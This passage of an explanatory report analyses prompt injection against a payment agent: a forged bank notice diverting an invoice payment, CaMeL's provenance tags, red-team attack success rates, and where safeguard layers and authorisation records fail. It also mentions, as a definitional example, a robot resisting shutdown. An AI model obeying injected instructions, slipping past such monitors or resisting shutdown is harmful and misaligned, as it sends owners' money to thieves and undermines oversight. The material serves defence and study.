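The middle column shows what each action needs from a stranger. Deleting an email needs nothing, so the firm can block strangers from influencing that action without interfering with the agent's job. A payment needs the amount, so the firm has to allow some influence and limit it.

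Untrusted data can also reach an action through storage. In the original theft, the agent copied the thief's account number into the supplier's record and then paid that account. Someone who checked only the payment would see that the number came from the firm's own accounting data, which looks like a trusted source. Restricting payments therefore achieves very little without also restricting edits to the supplier list.

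### CaMeL and the forged bank notice

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) proposed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). It extends the dual-LLM pattern, in which the planning model never reads untrusted text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL adds tags that record where each value came from and who may read it.

Suppose the owner asks a CaMeL agent to pay the invoice that is due today.

1. The planner, a language model that works only from the trusted request, writes a short program in a restricted version of Python:

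```
email = get_invoice_due_today()
bill  = read(email, "supplier, amount, account")
pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It fetches the email and tags it as coming from an outside sender.
3. For the second line, the interpreter passes the email to the reader, another language model, which has no tools. The reader returns a supplier's name, an amount and an account number. Any hidden commands in the email reach this model and may even take it over, but all it can do is return values.
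4. The interpreter stores the three values and gives each the email's tag.
5. Before running the third line, the interpreter checks the firm's policy. Suppose the policy is that an account number must come from the owner or from the supplier list, which only she can edit. This one came from an email, so the interpreter refuses the payment or holds it until she approves.

The tags have to survive any processing along the way. If the program computes a value z from x and y, a tracking system of this kind sets

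sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y) and readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

A value computed from other values inherits all of their sources, and only people allowed to read every input may read the result. Reformatting a thief's account number or combining it with trusted data therefore does not make it trusted.

Without the payee policy, the interpreter would pay £4,800 to the thief, even though the plan is sensible, the reader copies the account number accurately, and none of the thief's commands run. *CaMeLoT* notes that an injection which reaches the reader can only change the value of a variable, but the thief only needs to change one value, the account number that the program was already going to use. Keeping the planner away from the email stops him from adding a second payment or forwarding the owner's mail, but only a rule about where payees may come from will stop the first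 payment from going to him.

A better plan would ignore the account number in the email and look up the supplier's name in the list. But the name also came from the email, so under the formula above the resulting account number still has the email among its sources, and a strict policy would block every payment. The firm therefore needs an exception for any account on the list, whatever led the agent to it. Information-flow researchers call such a deliberate exception an *endorsement*. A stranger can then influence which listed supplier gets paid but can't get money sent to an unlisted account.

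### What CaMeL costs, and what came after it

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday jobs such as handling email and making bank transfers, with attacks planted in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all prompt injection attacks with comparable task performance. "Comparable" is a fair description, although CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an undefended agent (77% compared with 84%).

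That loss is larger for some tasks than for others. The planner has to write its program before any model has read the email. Loops and variables let the program handle any number of invoices for any amounts, so a firm that only wants its bills paid may lose very little. But no planner can work out the steps for "Do whatever my accountant asks for in her email" without reading the email, and CaMeL is designed to stop the email from determining the steps. Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which is work that task completion doesn't measure.

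*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) examines what a company would need to use CaMeL. Because CaMeL treats the model as a black box, a firm can put it around a rented model that it can't retrain. CaMeL also checks each outgoing message according to where its contents came from. Sandboxing (running the agent in a restricted environment) lacks this check, so if a sandbox allows outgoing email at all, an injected prompt can still make the agent send out secrets in a plausible message.

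The same paper criticises CaMeL's use of Python. Even the restricted version inherits features that make a program hard to analyse before it runs, such as the way errors redirect it. If odd text in an email causes an error, whether the next line runs depends on the email, even if that line uses no value from it. The paper recommends building the tags into the language's type system, so that software can detect a plan that would leak information and reject it before it starts.

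*CaMeLoT* (September 2026) also checks plans in advance, using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "No payment goes out before a lookup in the supplier list." It also addresses liveness, the property that something wanted eventually happens. For the firm, this could mean that each genuine invoice eventually gets paid or reaches the owner.

### Attack success rates in the system cards

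Few deployed agents come with guarantees of this kind, so most public evidence consists of attack success rates. Developers report many of these rates in system cards, the documents they publish about how they tested a new model.

The best-known figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark of Gray Swan, a security firm. Anthropic says that thousands of expert attackers competed to break frontier models, and that Gray Swan then selected the attacks that worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%. Anthropic charts separate rates for attacks planted in outside data and higher, combined rates that also include attacks by the user. The Decoder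 doesn't distinguish between the two, so 4.7% may overstate the risk from a single malicious email.

If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ, which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rate was close to this for ten attempts, at 33.6%, but far lower for a hundred, at 63%.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that no attack ever works in 37% of them, and that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working in the other 63%. The success rates would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, which is almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Many other mixtures would fit about as well. But if something like this is right, a firm can learn little about its own agent from the average. A persistent thief would almost certainly succeed against some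 firms but get nowhere against others, and a firm doesn't know which group it is in.

Anthropic had stopped reporting this benchmark by the time of Claude Opus 5 because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 uses a newer benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. It has 28 scenarios in which attackers try to cause irreversible harm, including unintended payments, and 1,130 attacks selected because they transferred well between models. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time.

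| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may include some, so in that respect the comparison doesn't favour Claude. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score isn't comparable because the model was one of the targets in the competition that supplied the attacks, and VentureBeat notes that Google's model card for Gemini 3 gives relative improvements but no absolute rates. Claude's earlier single-attempt rate of 4.7% and its later rate of 0.2% aren't comparable either, because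 the test changed in between.

Newer models have continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, although Anthropic warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5, released in October, is less resistant than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, and that most of its remaining weakness is in operating a computer through the screen. Haiku's lower resistance matters because firms tend to give cheap models routine work such as invoices.

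OpenAI reports that attackers succeeded against GPT-6 Astra within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time. This is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because OpenAI used a larger set of attacks (1,810) and tested Astra with safeguards on. Both companies also report results for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a rate of 20.0% on Anthropic's set and 27.0% on OpenAI's. Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's on OpenAI's set, and Opus 5's is a tenth of Sol's on Anthropic's. Opus 5 is therefore probably harder to attack than Astra, but these ratios might not hold on a different set of attacks.

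The models' ranking can also change from one test to another. In OpenAI's tests of attacks planted in outside content, TechRepublic reports average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna was therefore the most robust of the three against OpenAI's attacker, although it was the least robust against Gray Swan's. Astra's rate on the OpenAI test was 0.21%, down from Sol's 3.77%. Astra was also trained against GPT-Red, the model that produced these attacks, so the improvement may be partly specific to that attacker.

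### How much a score of zero is worth

Anthropic tested Opus 5's browser use in 129 environments it had built, containing attacks by professional red-teamers, and gave the attacker ten attempts in each. No attempt succeeded when a set of safeguards called auto mode was on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that this result depends on auto mode. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts worked, and at least one succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments.

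Zero successes in 129 independent trials give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/129, or 2.3%. If the true rate were 2%, 129 trials would still produce no successes about 7% of the time. Counting all 1,290 attempts would lower the limit to 0.23%, but that would be wrong because the ten attempts in each environment are far from independent. The 2.3% limit also assumes that real web pages resemble the 129 environments, which Anthropic chose so that the model would always see the attack. A 2% rate would matter more for agents than for most products, because one malicious page can attack every agent that reads it.

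The result is also stronger evidence about auto mode than about Opus 5. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 did far worse, with at least one successful attack in 71 of the 129 environments, but it too scored zero with auto mode on. Auto mode has two layers. Probes inspect incoming content for injected instructions, and a classifier blocks outgoing tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that the layers fail independently because they act at different points. If so, and if each missed 5% of attacks, only 0.25% would get past both. But acting at different points doesn't make their misses independent, because some attacks are hard for both to catch. The forged bank notice, for example, contains no instruction for the probes to find, and paying a supplier's invoice is the sort of call the classifier should let through.

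Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that many published defences failed once attackers adapted to them. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks based on earlier results. Shade made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 40 coding scenarios. The attack success rate was 0.56% counted by attempt, but 32.5% counted by scenario, because at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40. In computer use, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios.

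Anthropic considers these tests harsh because a real attacker can't practise on the exact task and risks detection with each attempt. For coding, however, Shade learned its attacks on earlier models before using them on Opus 5, so an attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might have done better.

An adaptive test can also stop being informative when the attacker is too weak for the model. In late 2025, none of Shade's attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded in computer use, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. Anthropic concluded that it needed stronger attacks. A few months later, VentureBeat reports, the system card for the next model, Opus 4.6, showed that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded in graphical computer use. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Opus 4.6 may have been easier to manipulate, but a stronger attacker seems the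 more likely explanation, in which case the earlier zero mostly reflected the old attacker's limits.

The published test closest to the invoice case involved dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, built on GPT-6 Astra. GPT-Red wrote malicious emails with realistic senders, some of them meant to divert payments, and had access to the rules about when a dot must ask its user for confirmation. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. The upper limit on the success rate is 0.02% if the emails were independent trials and 3% if only the runs were independent, and the correct limit is probably between the two. In a second test, GPT-Red kept revising a single email based on the dot's responses, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

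OpenAI also had people attack dots, a sensible precaution because, in Anthropic's experience, human researchers consistently find creative attacks that automated systems miss. The testers posed as coworkers, marketplaces and other agents. Hidden instructions and malicious attachments mostly failed, but early tests revealed problems with how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules and reports that this fixed the problems in the scenarios it tested again. Although the measured attack success rate for dots was zero, OpenAI was still working on known vulnerabilities at launch. It justified launching on the grounds that exploiting them usually took a lot of preparation, as well as very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

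## What an intention is

To find out whether the invoice agent intended to pay the supplier or only to empty its list of unpaid invoices, someone first has to know what it means to intend something. Philosophers have long asked what intentions are in people, and computer scientists have turned some of their answers into definitions precise enough to apply to a program.

### Reasons and plans

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that intention appears in three forms. A bookkeeper can intend to pay a bill next Friday, pay it intentionally, and pay it with the intention of settling a debt. The third form matters most for AI agents because it concerns the outcome a person acts to achieve.

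Anscombe tied intentional action to the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for a reason. The bookkeeper can say she made the payment because the invoice was due. She may also be able to explain how she came to type a 7 instead of a 1, but she had no reason for the slip. Anscombe also thought that people who act intentionally know what they are doing and why. A language model can answer "Why?" too, but its answer is generated text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what led to the payment.

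For Michael Bratman, an intention is a commitment to a plan, which is usually incomplete at first. The owner of the firm might want to change banks more than she wants anything else and still not have decided to do it. Once she decides, she stops reconsidering, works out the steps and turns down arrangements that would conflict with them. An intention also differs from a prediction, since she can predict that changing banks will annoy her accountant without intending to annoy him.

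Bratman's best-known example compares two bombers. Terror Bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. Strategic Bomber destroys a weapons factory, knowing that just as many civilians nearby will die. Both expect the deaths, but only Terror Bomber intends them, as a means of breaking morale. According to Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman drew on earlier cases by Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett.

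The difference shows in how they plan. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the civilians, can't do anything that would prompt them to leave beforehand, and has a reason to try again if they survive. Strategic Bomber has none of these concerns, and if the civilians leave the night before, he carries on. Similarly, if the bank returned the supplier's payment, an agent that intended the supplier to be paid would look for another way to pay, but an agent that only wanted a shorter list wouldn't, unless the invoice reappeared on it.

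### Commitment as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned Bratman's idea into a formal logic for artificial agents. Its central concept is the *persistent goal*. As Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate it, an agent has a persistent goal that p if:

1. it has chosen that p will be true later;
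2. it believes that p isn't true now;
3. it won't give up that choice until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be.

An agent *intends* that p if it has a persistent goal of bringing p about through its own action, believing beforehand that the action will achieve p. If the agent intends to pay a supplier and the owner pays in cash instead, the debt is settled, but the agent hasn't carried out its intention.

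The logic is supposed to keep side effects out of an agent's intentions. In lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017), someone intends to go to the dentist and believes that it will hurt, but doesn't intend the pain. She isn't committed to it, since she wouldn't seek pain if the treatment turned out to be painless. Creel and colleagues acknowledge that neither Cohen and Levesque's theory nor their own revision fully solves the side-effect problem.

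Munindar Singh found that the second condition prevents an agent from intentionally doing the same thing twice in a row, since the agent would have to believe it hadn't just done it. An invoice agent that had just paid a £50 bill couldn't intend to make an identical payment for the next one. Singh also found that an agent couldn't work on two plans at once unless it knew in advance how to interleave their steps.

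Singh's other objection concerns the assumption that no agent pursues a goal forever. Suppose an agent has a persistent goal and never comes to believe it impossible. It must give up the goal eventually, and by the third condition it can do so only once it believes the goal achieved. If it is always right when it believes this, the goal must come true, even if the agent never acts on it.

Creel and colleagues fix these problems by linking each action to an expected outcome. The second £50 payment can then be intentional because it settles a different bill. They also distinguish a commitment from a complete plan for carrying it out, and assume that agents don't put things off forever.

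### Reasons that would disappear

Cohen and Levesque's logic suits programs with explicit beliefs and goals, but a trained language model has no list of goals to look up. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention using only an agent's utility, a number for how good each outcome is for the agent, and the probabilities the agent assigns to the ways the world might work. The idea is that an agent acting for the sake of an outcome would lose its reason to act if it were going to get that outcome anyway.

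More exactly, an agent that does a *intends to affect* the variables O if O is part of some set O′ such that

E[utility of a] ≤ max over a′ in R of E[utility of a′, with O′ fixed as a would have left it],

and no smaller part of O′ would satisfy this. E is the expected value, and R is a set of other actions for comparison.

The paper explains why intention must be tested on sets of outcomes with the story of Louis, who plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Suppose each death is worth 50 units of utility to Louis. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to gain the 50 from Sibella's death, and vice versa. Testing one death at a time would therefore imply that he intends neither. He would lose his reason to plant the bomb only if both were going to die anyway, so he intends both. If Rufus's death were instead worth 100 and Sibella's nothing,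 Louis would lose his reason as long as Rufus was going to die anyway, so Sibella's death is a side effect.

An agent *intends to bring about* an outcome if it intends to affect the relevant variable and likes that outcome best of those it considers possible. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends the patient's survival even if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that if the chance of remission is only 30%, people would more naturally say that the surgeon *hopes* for it.

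Which outcomes count as intended depends partly on which alternatives the model includes. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job with the same pay.

The choice of variables also affects what a person counts as intending. In one version of the trolley problem, pulling a lever sends a runaway trolley into one man, whose body stops it before it hits five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the same person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model.

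### The definition by Ward and colleagues

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) builds on this account. Under its informal definition, an agent intended its action to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he were going to get it anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

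To state this exactly, Ward and colleagues use a structural causal influence model, a diagram in which an arrow from variable X to variable Y means that Y depends directly on X. One variable is the agent's decision, one or more give the agent's utility, and chance variables describe everything else. Each variable except the decision has a function that determines its value from a random factor and the variables that point to it. A *setting* gives a value to every random factor. Guaranteeing an outcome means overriding a variable's function so that the variable takes a chosen value whatever the agent does.

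Let π be the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. The agent *intentionally causes* the outcomes of the variables O in setting e if:

1. there is a set of variables Y that includes O, and a set of settings for each variable in Y, with e in the set for every variable in O;
2. for some alternative policy π̂, E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π̂, with each variable in Y fixed, in its own settings, at the value π would give it];
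3. no variable in Y, and no setting in any of the sets, could be left out without making the second condition false.

The paper illustrates the definition with a robot surgeon operating on a patient with a brain tumour. Suppose the surgery saves the patient in 10% of settings, the patient never survives without it, and the robot assigns a utility of 1 to survival and 0 to death. Operating then has an expected utility of 0.1, and withholding surgery has an expected utility of 0. If survival were guaranteed in the settings where surgery works, withholding it would also have an expected utility of 0.1, so the robot intends survival in those settings. Guaranteeing death in the other 90% would leave the expected utility of withholding surgery at 0, so the robot doesn't intend death. Fixing the result in every setting would satisfy the second condition but not the third, because the settings where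 surgery fails add nothing to the expected utility.

Considering settings separately also corrects a mistake in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose a video app's algorithm does best when a user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't make that happen. Under their definition, the algorithm intends this outcome because it is best, but doesn't intend the viewing it causes by recommending addictive videos. Ward and colleagues prove that under their own definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision actually causes that outcome in its own model of the world.

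They also prove that an intended outcome must lie on a path of arrows from the decision to the utility. Intended outcomes include means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and run the machine. If it resists being switched off so that it can finish the job, it also intends to stay on.

### The invoice agent's intention

In the simplest model of the invoice case, the agent can pay the new account or leave the invoice for the owner. It believes the thief's email, so in its model a payment to the new account reaches the supplier. The payment also removes the invoice from the list, while leaving the invoice for the owner has neither effect.

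Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if the supplier has its money and 0 otherwise, minus 0.01 for the effort of making a payment. Paying is worth 0.99 and waiting is worth 0. If the supplier were certain to get its money anyway, waiting would be worth 1, so the agent intends the supplier to be paid. If the invoice were certain to disappear from the list anyway, waiting would still be worth 0, so the agent doesn't intend to clear the list. An agent whose utility depends only on the list intends to clear it, but doesn't intend the supplier to be paid. Both agents intend the new account to receive £4,800, because this is their means of achieving their goals.

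The owner can't look up either agent's utility. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version of their definition, in which a tester fixes an outcome and observes whether the agent changes what it does. Here the two agents behave differently, provided they believe what the tester tells them:

| What the tester fixes | Agent that wants the supplier paid | Agent that wants the list cleared |
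| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Pays | Pays |
| The supplier already has its money, but the invoice is still listed | Doesn't pay | Pays again |
| The invoice is off the list, but the supplier hasn't been paid | Pays | Doesn't pay |

The 0.01 breaks ties. Without it, an agent that knew the supplier already had its money would have no reason to prefer paying again or not paying, and a tester could learn nothing from its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions of their definition agree if the agent acts optimally whatever the tester fixes and departs from its default behaviour only to gain something. It is unclear how closely real systems meet these conditions.

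### Tests on a game player and on GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers placed a coin in front of this agent, it still continued to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't by itself a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, did change its route, so by this test it intended to get the coin. The full definition would require checking every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, which Ward and colleagues call infeasible.

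The tests on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, were demonstrations and did not measure how often it behaves this way. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it advised him to take the aspirin unless he was allergic. This change in advice is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical attention.

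In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user had mentioned bananas, but kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "monkey" as a means of getting them to say "banana".

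One result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because it refused once he said he had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the added sentence may have changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence changed more than the outcome it was meant to fix, which is a risk whenever testers fix outcomes by describing them in words.

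### Deception, indifference and changing goals

Both later definitions depend on what the agent believes, and both papers test this with a case from Roderick Chisholm. On his way to murder his uncle, Louis gets so agitated that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him in this way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

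The deceived invoice agent is in a similar position. It intended the new account to receive £4,800, but it didn't intend to enrich a thief, because it didn't know a thief was involved. An accurate check of its intentions before the payment would have found nothing wrong, but a careless check might make it look guilty. If a tester told the agent that a thief had already received £4,800 through that account, the agent would probably stop paying because it had just learned about the fraud. A tester who overlooked that reason could conclude that the agent had been trying to enrich the thief and had stopped because he already had the money.

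Indifference is a bigger problem for using intentions as evidence of safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case adapted from Anscombe, in which a man paid to pump water into a house carries on after learning that the water is poisoned. He doesn't intend or want to harm the inhabitants, yet he poisons them intentionally. Ward and colleagues' definition deliberately excludes such harm. It covers what lawyers call direct intent, in which the agent wants the result. Indirect intent also includes side effects that are almost certain, such as the deaths of passengers when somebody blows up a plane for the insurance money.

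Now suppose the invoice agent wants only to clear its list, suspects that the account belongs to a thief, and pays anyway. It still doesn't intend the theft, but that would do little to reassure the owner. She would need to know what harm the agent foresees and what it would give up to avoid it. One way to find out is to offer the agent a slightly slower way to clear the list without paying the thief.

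Ward and colleagues' definition is also hard to apply to an agent whose goal changes during a task. It assumes that the agent makes a single decision, the choice of a policy, which settles its later actions. If an email could replace the agent's goal halfway through, either that change is part of the original policy or there are two agents to assess, one before the email and one after.

Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent with a persistent goal drops it only after coming to believe that it has been achieved or is impossible. If an agent is working hard to pay a supplier and stops because an email told it to, then by this definition it never had a persistent goal of paying the supplier. The problem is that nobody could have established beforehand that the agent had the goal without knowing how it would respond to the email.

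But an owner wouldn't want complete persistence. If she cancels an order, paying the invoice is still possible, so a completely persistent agent would keep trying to pay. Cohen and Levesque also allow goals that depend on a condition, such as the owner still wanting the bill paid. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) instead treats intentions as separate from beliefs and goals, which lets a designer choose among strategies for keeping or dropping intentions. The most flexible strategy drops an intention once it no longer serves one of the agent's goals. The owner could then cancel a payment, but so could a thief who was able to change the agent's goals.

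### Useful predictions or inner states

These definitions specify when an agent has an intention, assuming that it has beliefs and preferences. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have beliefs and preferences. Daniel Dennett held that people attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to a system because this helps them predict what it will do, an approach he called the *intentional stance*. For example, someone playing chess against a computer can predict its moves better by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its circuits. On Dennett's view, if such predictions work reliably across a wide range of circumstances, that is enough for the system to have beliefs, desires and intentions.

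Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition is close to this view. It can attribute intentions to almost anything that adapts its behaviour, and they consider it more appropriate for systems that are better described by a model of a rational agent.

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay on the website LessWrong, shows how such a description can fail. The essay describes a hypothetical robot that fires a laser at anything blue its camera detects. The robot seems to have the goal of eliminating blue objects. But when a grey projector displays a blue hologram, the robot keeps shooting at the hologram and ignores the projector. We could predict this from how the robot works, but not from its apparent goal. The example is compatible with Dennett's view, which requires predictions to work widely, but it shows that a successful prediction proves little if all the tests are similar.

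Realists reply that an intention is a state inside the agent that helps to cause its behaviour. On this view, two agents could behave identically even though only one has the intention. Ned Block imagined a machine that could sound intelligent in conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table, without doing any reasoning. The path from intention to action also seems to matter, because an intention can cause the intended behaviour without the agent doing it intentionally. In a case discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man intends to shake as a signal to his accomplice, and the thought makes him so nervous that he shakes.

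Dennett could answer that a table like Block's would be too large to exist, so any real system with such varied abilities must be organised in a way worth describing as beliefs and goals. The disagreement may matter less to the owner than to philosophers, because she mainly wants to know what the agent will do in untested situations. But realists have a point that matters to her too, because if an inner state explains why the agent pays suppliers, finding that state could help predict what it would do in an untested case where the list no longer matches the supplier.

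### Weights, character or run

For a language model, it is also unclear what would have the intention. It could be the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. It could be the trained character, usually meaning the stable tendencies that training gives the model, such as helpfulness. Or it could be a single run, in which the model works through one task with one context.

The weights are a poor candidate for an intention to pay a particular supplier, because the same weights may be serving thousands of firms at once, most of which have never heard of that supplier. Ward and colleagues' formal treatment of GPT-4 suggests a better description, in which the model is a function that takes a situation and returns a policy. The function stays the same across conversations, but the policy, and any intention that goes with it, depends on the situation. For example, GPT-4 intended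 to make a user say "banana" only when it was instructed to.

Character is a better candidate for general aims. Nobody in that conversation told GPT-4 to get medical help for the man with chest pain, and the paper attributes the intention to fine-tuning, the later training that made the model helpful and harmless. But fine-tuning might have given the model only a tendency to form certain intentions when a situation calls for them, much as a kind person doesn't intend to help a stranger before meeting one.

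The intention to pay this invoice therefore most plausibly belongs to the run, meaning the model together with its context. Bratman's commitments have to last long enough to guide later steps, and much of what carries the invoice agent's plan from one step to the next is text in the context, including its own notes. If the scaffolding restarts the agent with those notes, the plan may continue, although this is technically a new run. Editing the notes before the restart may change the plan without changing the weights or the character.

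Anyone who claims that an agent "intends to pay only genuine suppliers" should specify whether they mean a general tendency or what the agent is pursuing in one run. Studying the weights might reveal the tendency, but it can't show what the agent is pursuing in a particular run after reading the morning's email.

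## What the user authorised and whether the agent keeps to it

In commerce, "verifiable intent" means the customer's intent, not the agent's. When an agent places an order, the shop and the bank that issued the card need to know whether a real customer asked for it, but not what the agent is pursuing. They need evidence of the agent's *authorisation*, which is what the principal has permitted, as recorded in instructions, limits or signed credentials. Authorisation is much easier to check than a language model's intentions because a customer can put her permission in writing and sign it.

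### From an instruction to a signed record

In March 2026 Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a framework it developed with Google. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised.

The framework relies on digital signatures. A signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it and detect later changes to the signed text. The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), covers purchases the agent makes alone as follows:

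1. A credential provider, such as the customer's bank, signs a credential that links her email address and the last four digits of her card to her device's public key. This credential lasts about a year.
2. Her device signs two *mandates*, one for what the agent may buy and one for how it may pay. They set limits, such as a range of amounts and a list of approved merchants, and name the agent's public key. They last between 24 hours and 30 days.
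3. The agent chooses a product, puts together the order and signs two more records, which last about five minutes. The payment network gets the final payment details, and the merchant gets the final order. Both records contain the same hash (a short code computed from the order), which ties the payment to that order.
4. The merchant and the network trace the signatures back from the agent to the customer's device and then to the credential provider. They also check the final values against her limits.

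If the customer is present, she reviews the finished order and signs that instead. That signature is valid for about 15 minutes, and the agent only passes it on. In both versions, each party sees only the details it needs.

Software enforces only some of what the customer asks for. If she wants a blue racket for under $300 from a particular shop, the price and the shop are enforceable limits, but the colour is only descriptive information, as are brand and size.

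Google also has the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys, explains that AP2 standardises how the parties define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how they prove it. The companies have contributed both to the Alliance, which is turning them into common standards.

According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the shopping agent translates the customer's words into the contents of a mandate, which a *trusted surface* then shows her. A trusted surface is a screen that the other parties trust to obtain her informed consent. For purchases made in her absence, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back its interpretation of her request, which she approves with a fingerprint or something similar. A merchant who is unsure what she wants can require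 her to return and confirm.

The merchant can't see whether the user read the screen. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes one arrangement in which the merchant relies on the issuer of the user's credential to make sure that the surface creates mandates only after getting the user's consent. The signature therefore proves only that the user's device signed, and the merchant has to trust the issuer and the surface that the user consented.

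### What the record would prove about the invoice

AP2's initial version supports cards and similar payment methods, with bank transfers to follow. But suppose the invoice firm's bank already accepted such credentials, and the owner signed a mandate letting her agent pay invoices of up to £5,000 each for the next 30 days.

If she also limited payees to the accounts on her supplier list, the thief's account would fail the check and the bank would refuse the payment. If she left the payee open, the thief would receive £4,800, because every signature would be valid and every value would be within her limits. The same would happen if the agent believed the thief's email and drafted a mandate naming the new account, and she approved it without noticing.

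| Question after the payment | What the signed records establish |
| --- | --- |
| Did the owner's device sign these limits? | Yes |
| Did the key she authorised for the agent sign this payment? | Yes |
| Were the amount, payee and time within the limits? | Yes |
| Did she understand what she was approving? | Only as far as one trusts the surface |
| Does the account belong to the supplier? | Nothing |
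| Would she have wanted to make this payment? | Nothing |

An arbitrator could use these records to reject a false claim that the agent had no permission to pay. The records might also weaken the owner's case, because they show that she authorised payments of this kind. Mastercard leaves the rules for resolving disputes outside the specification.

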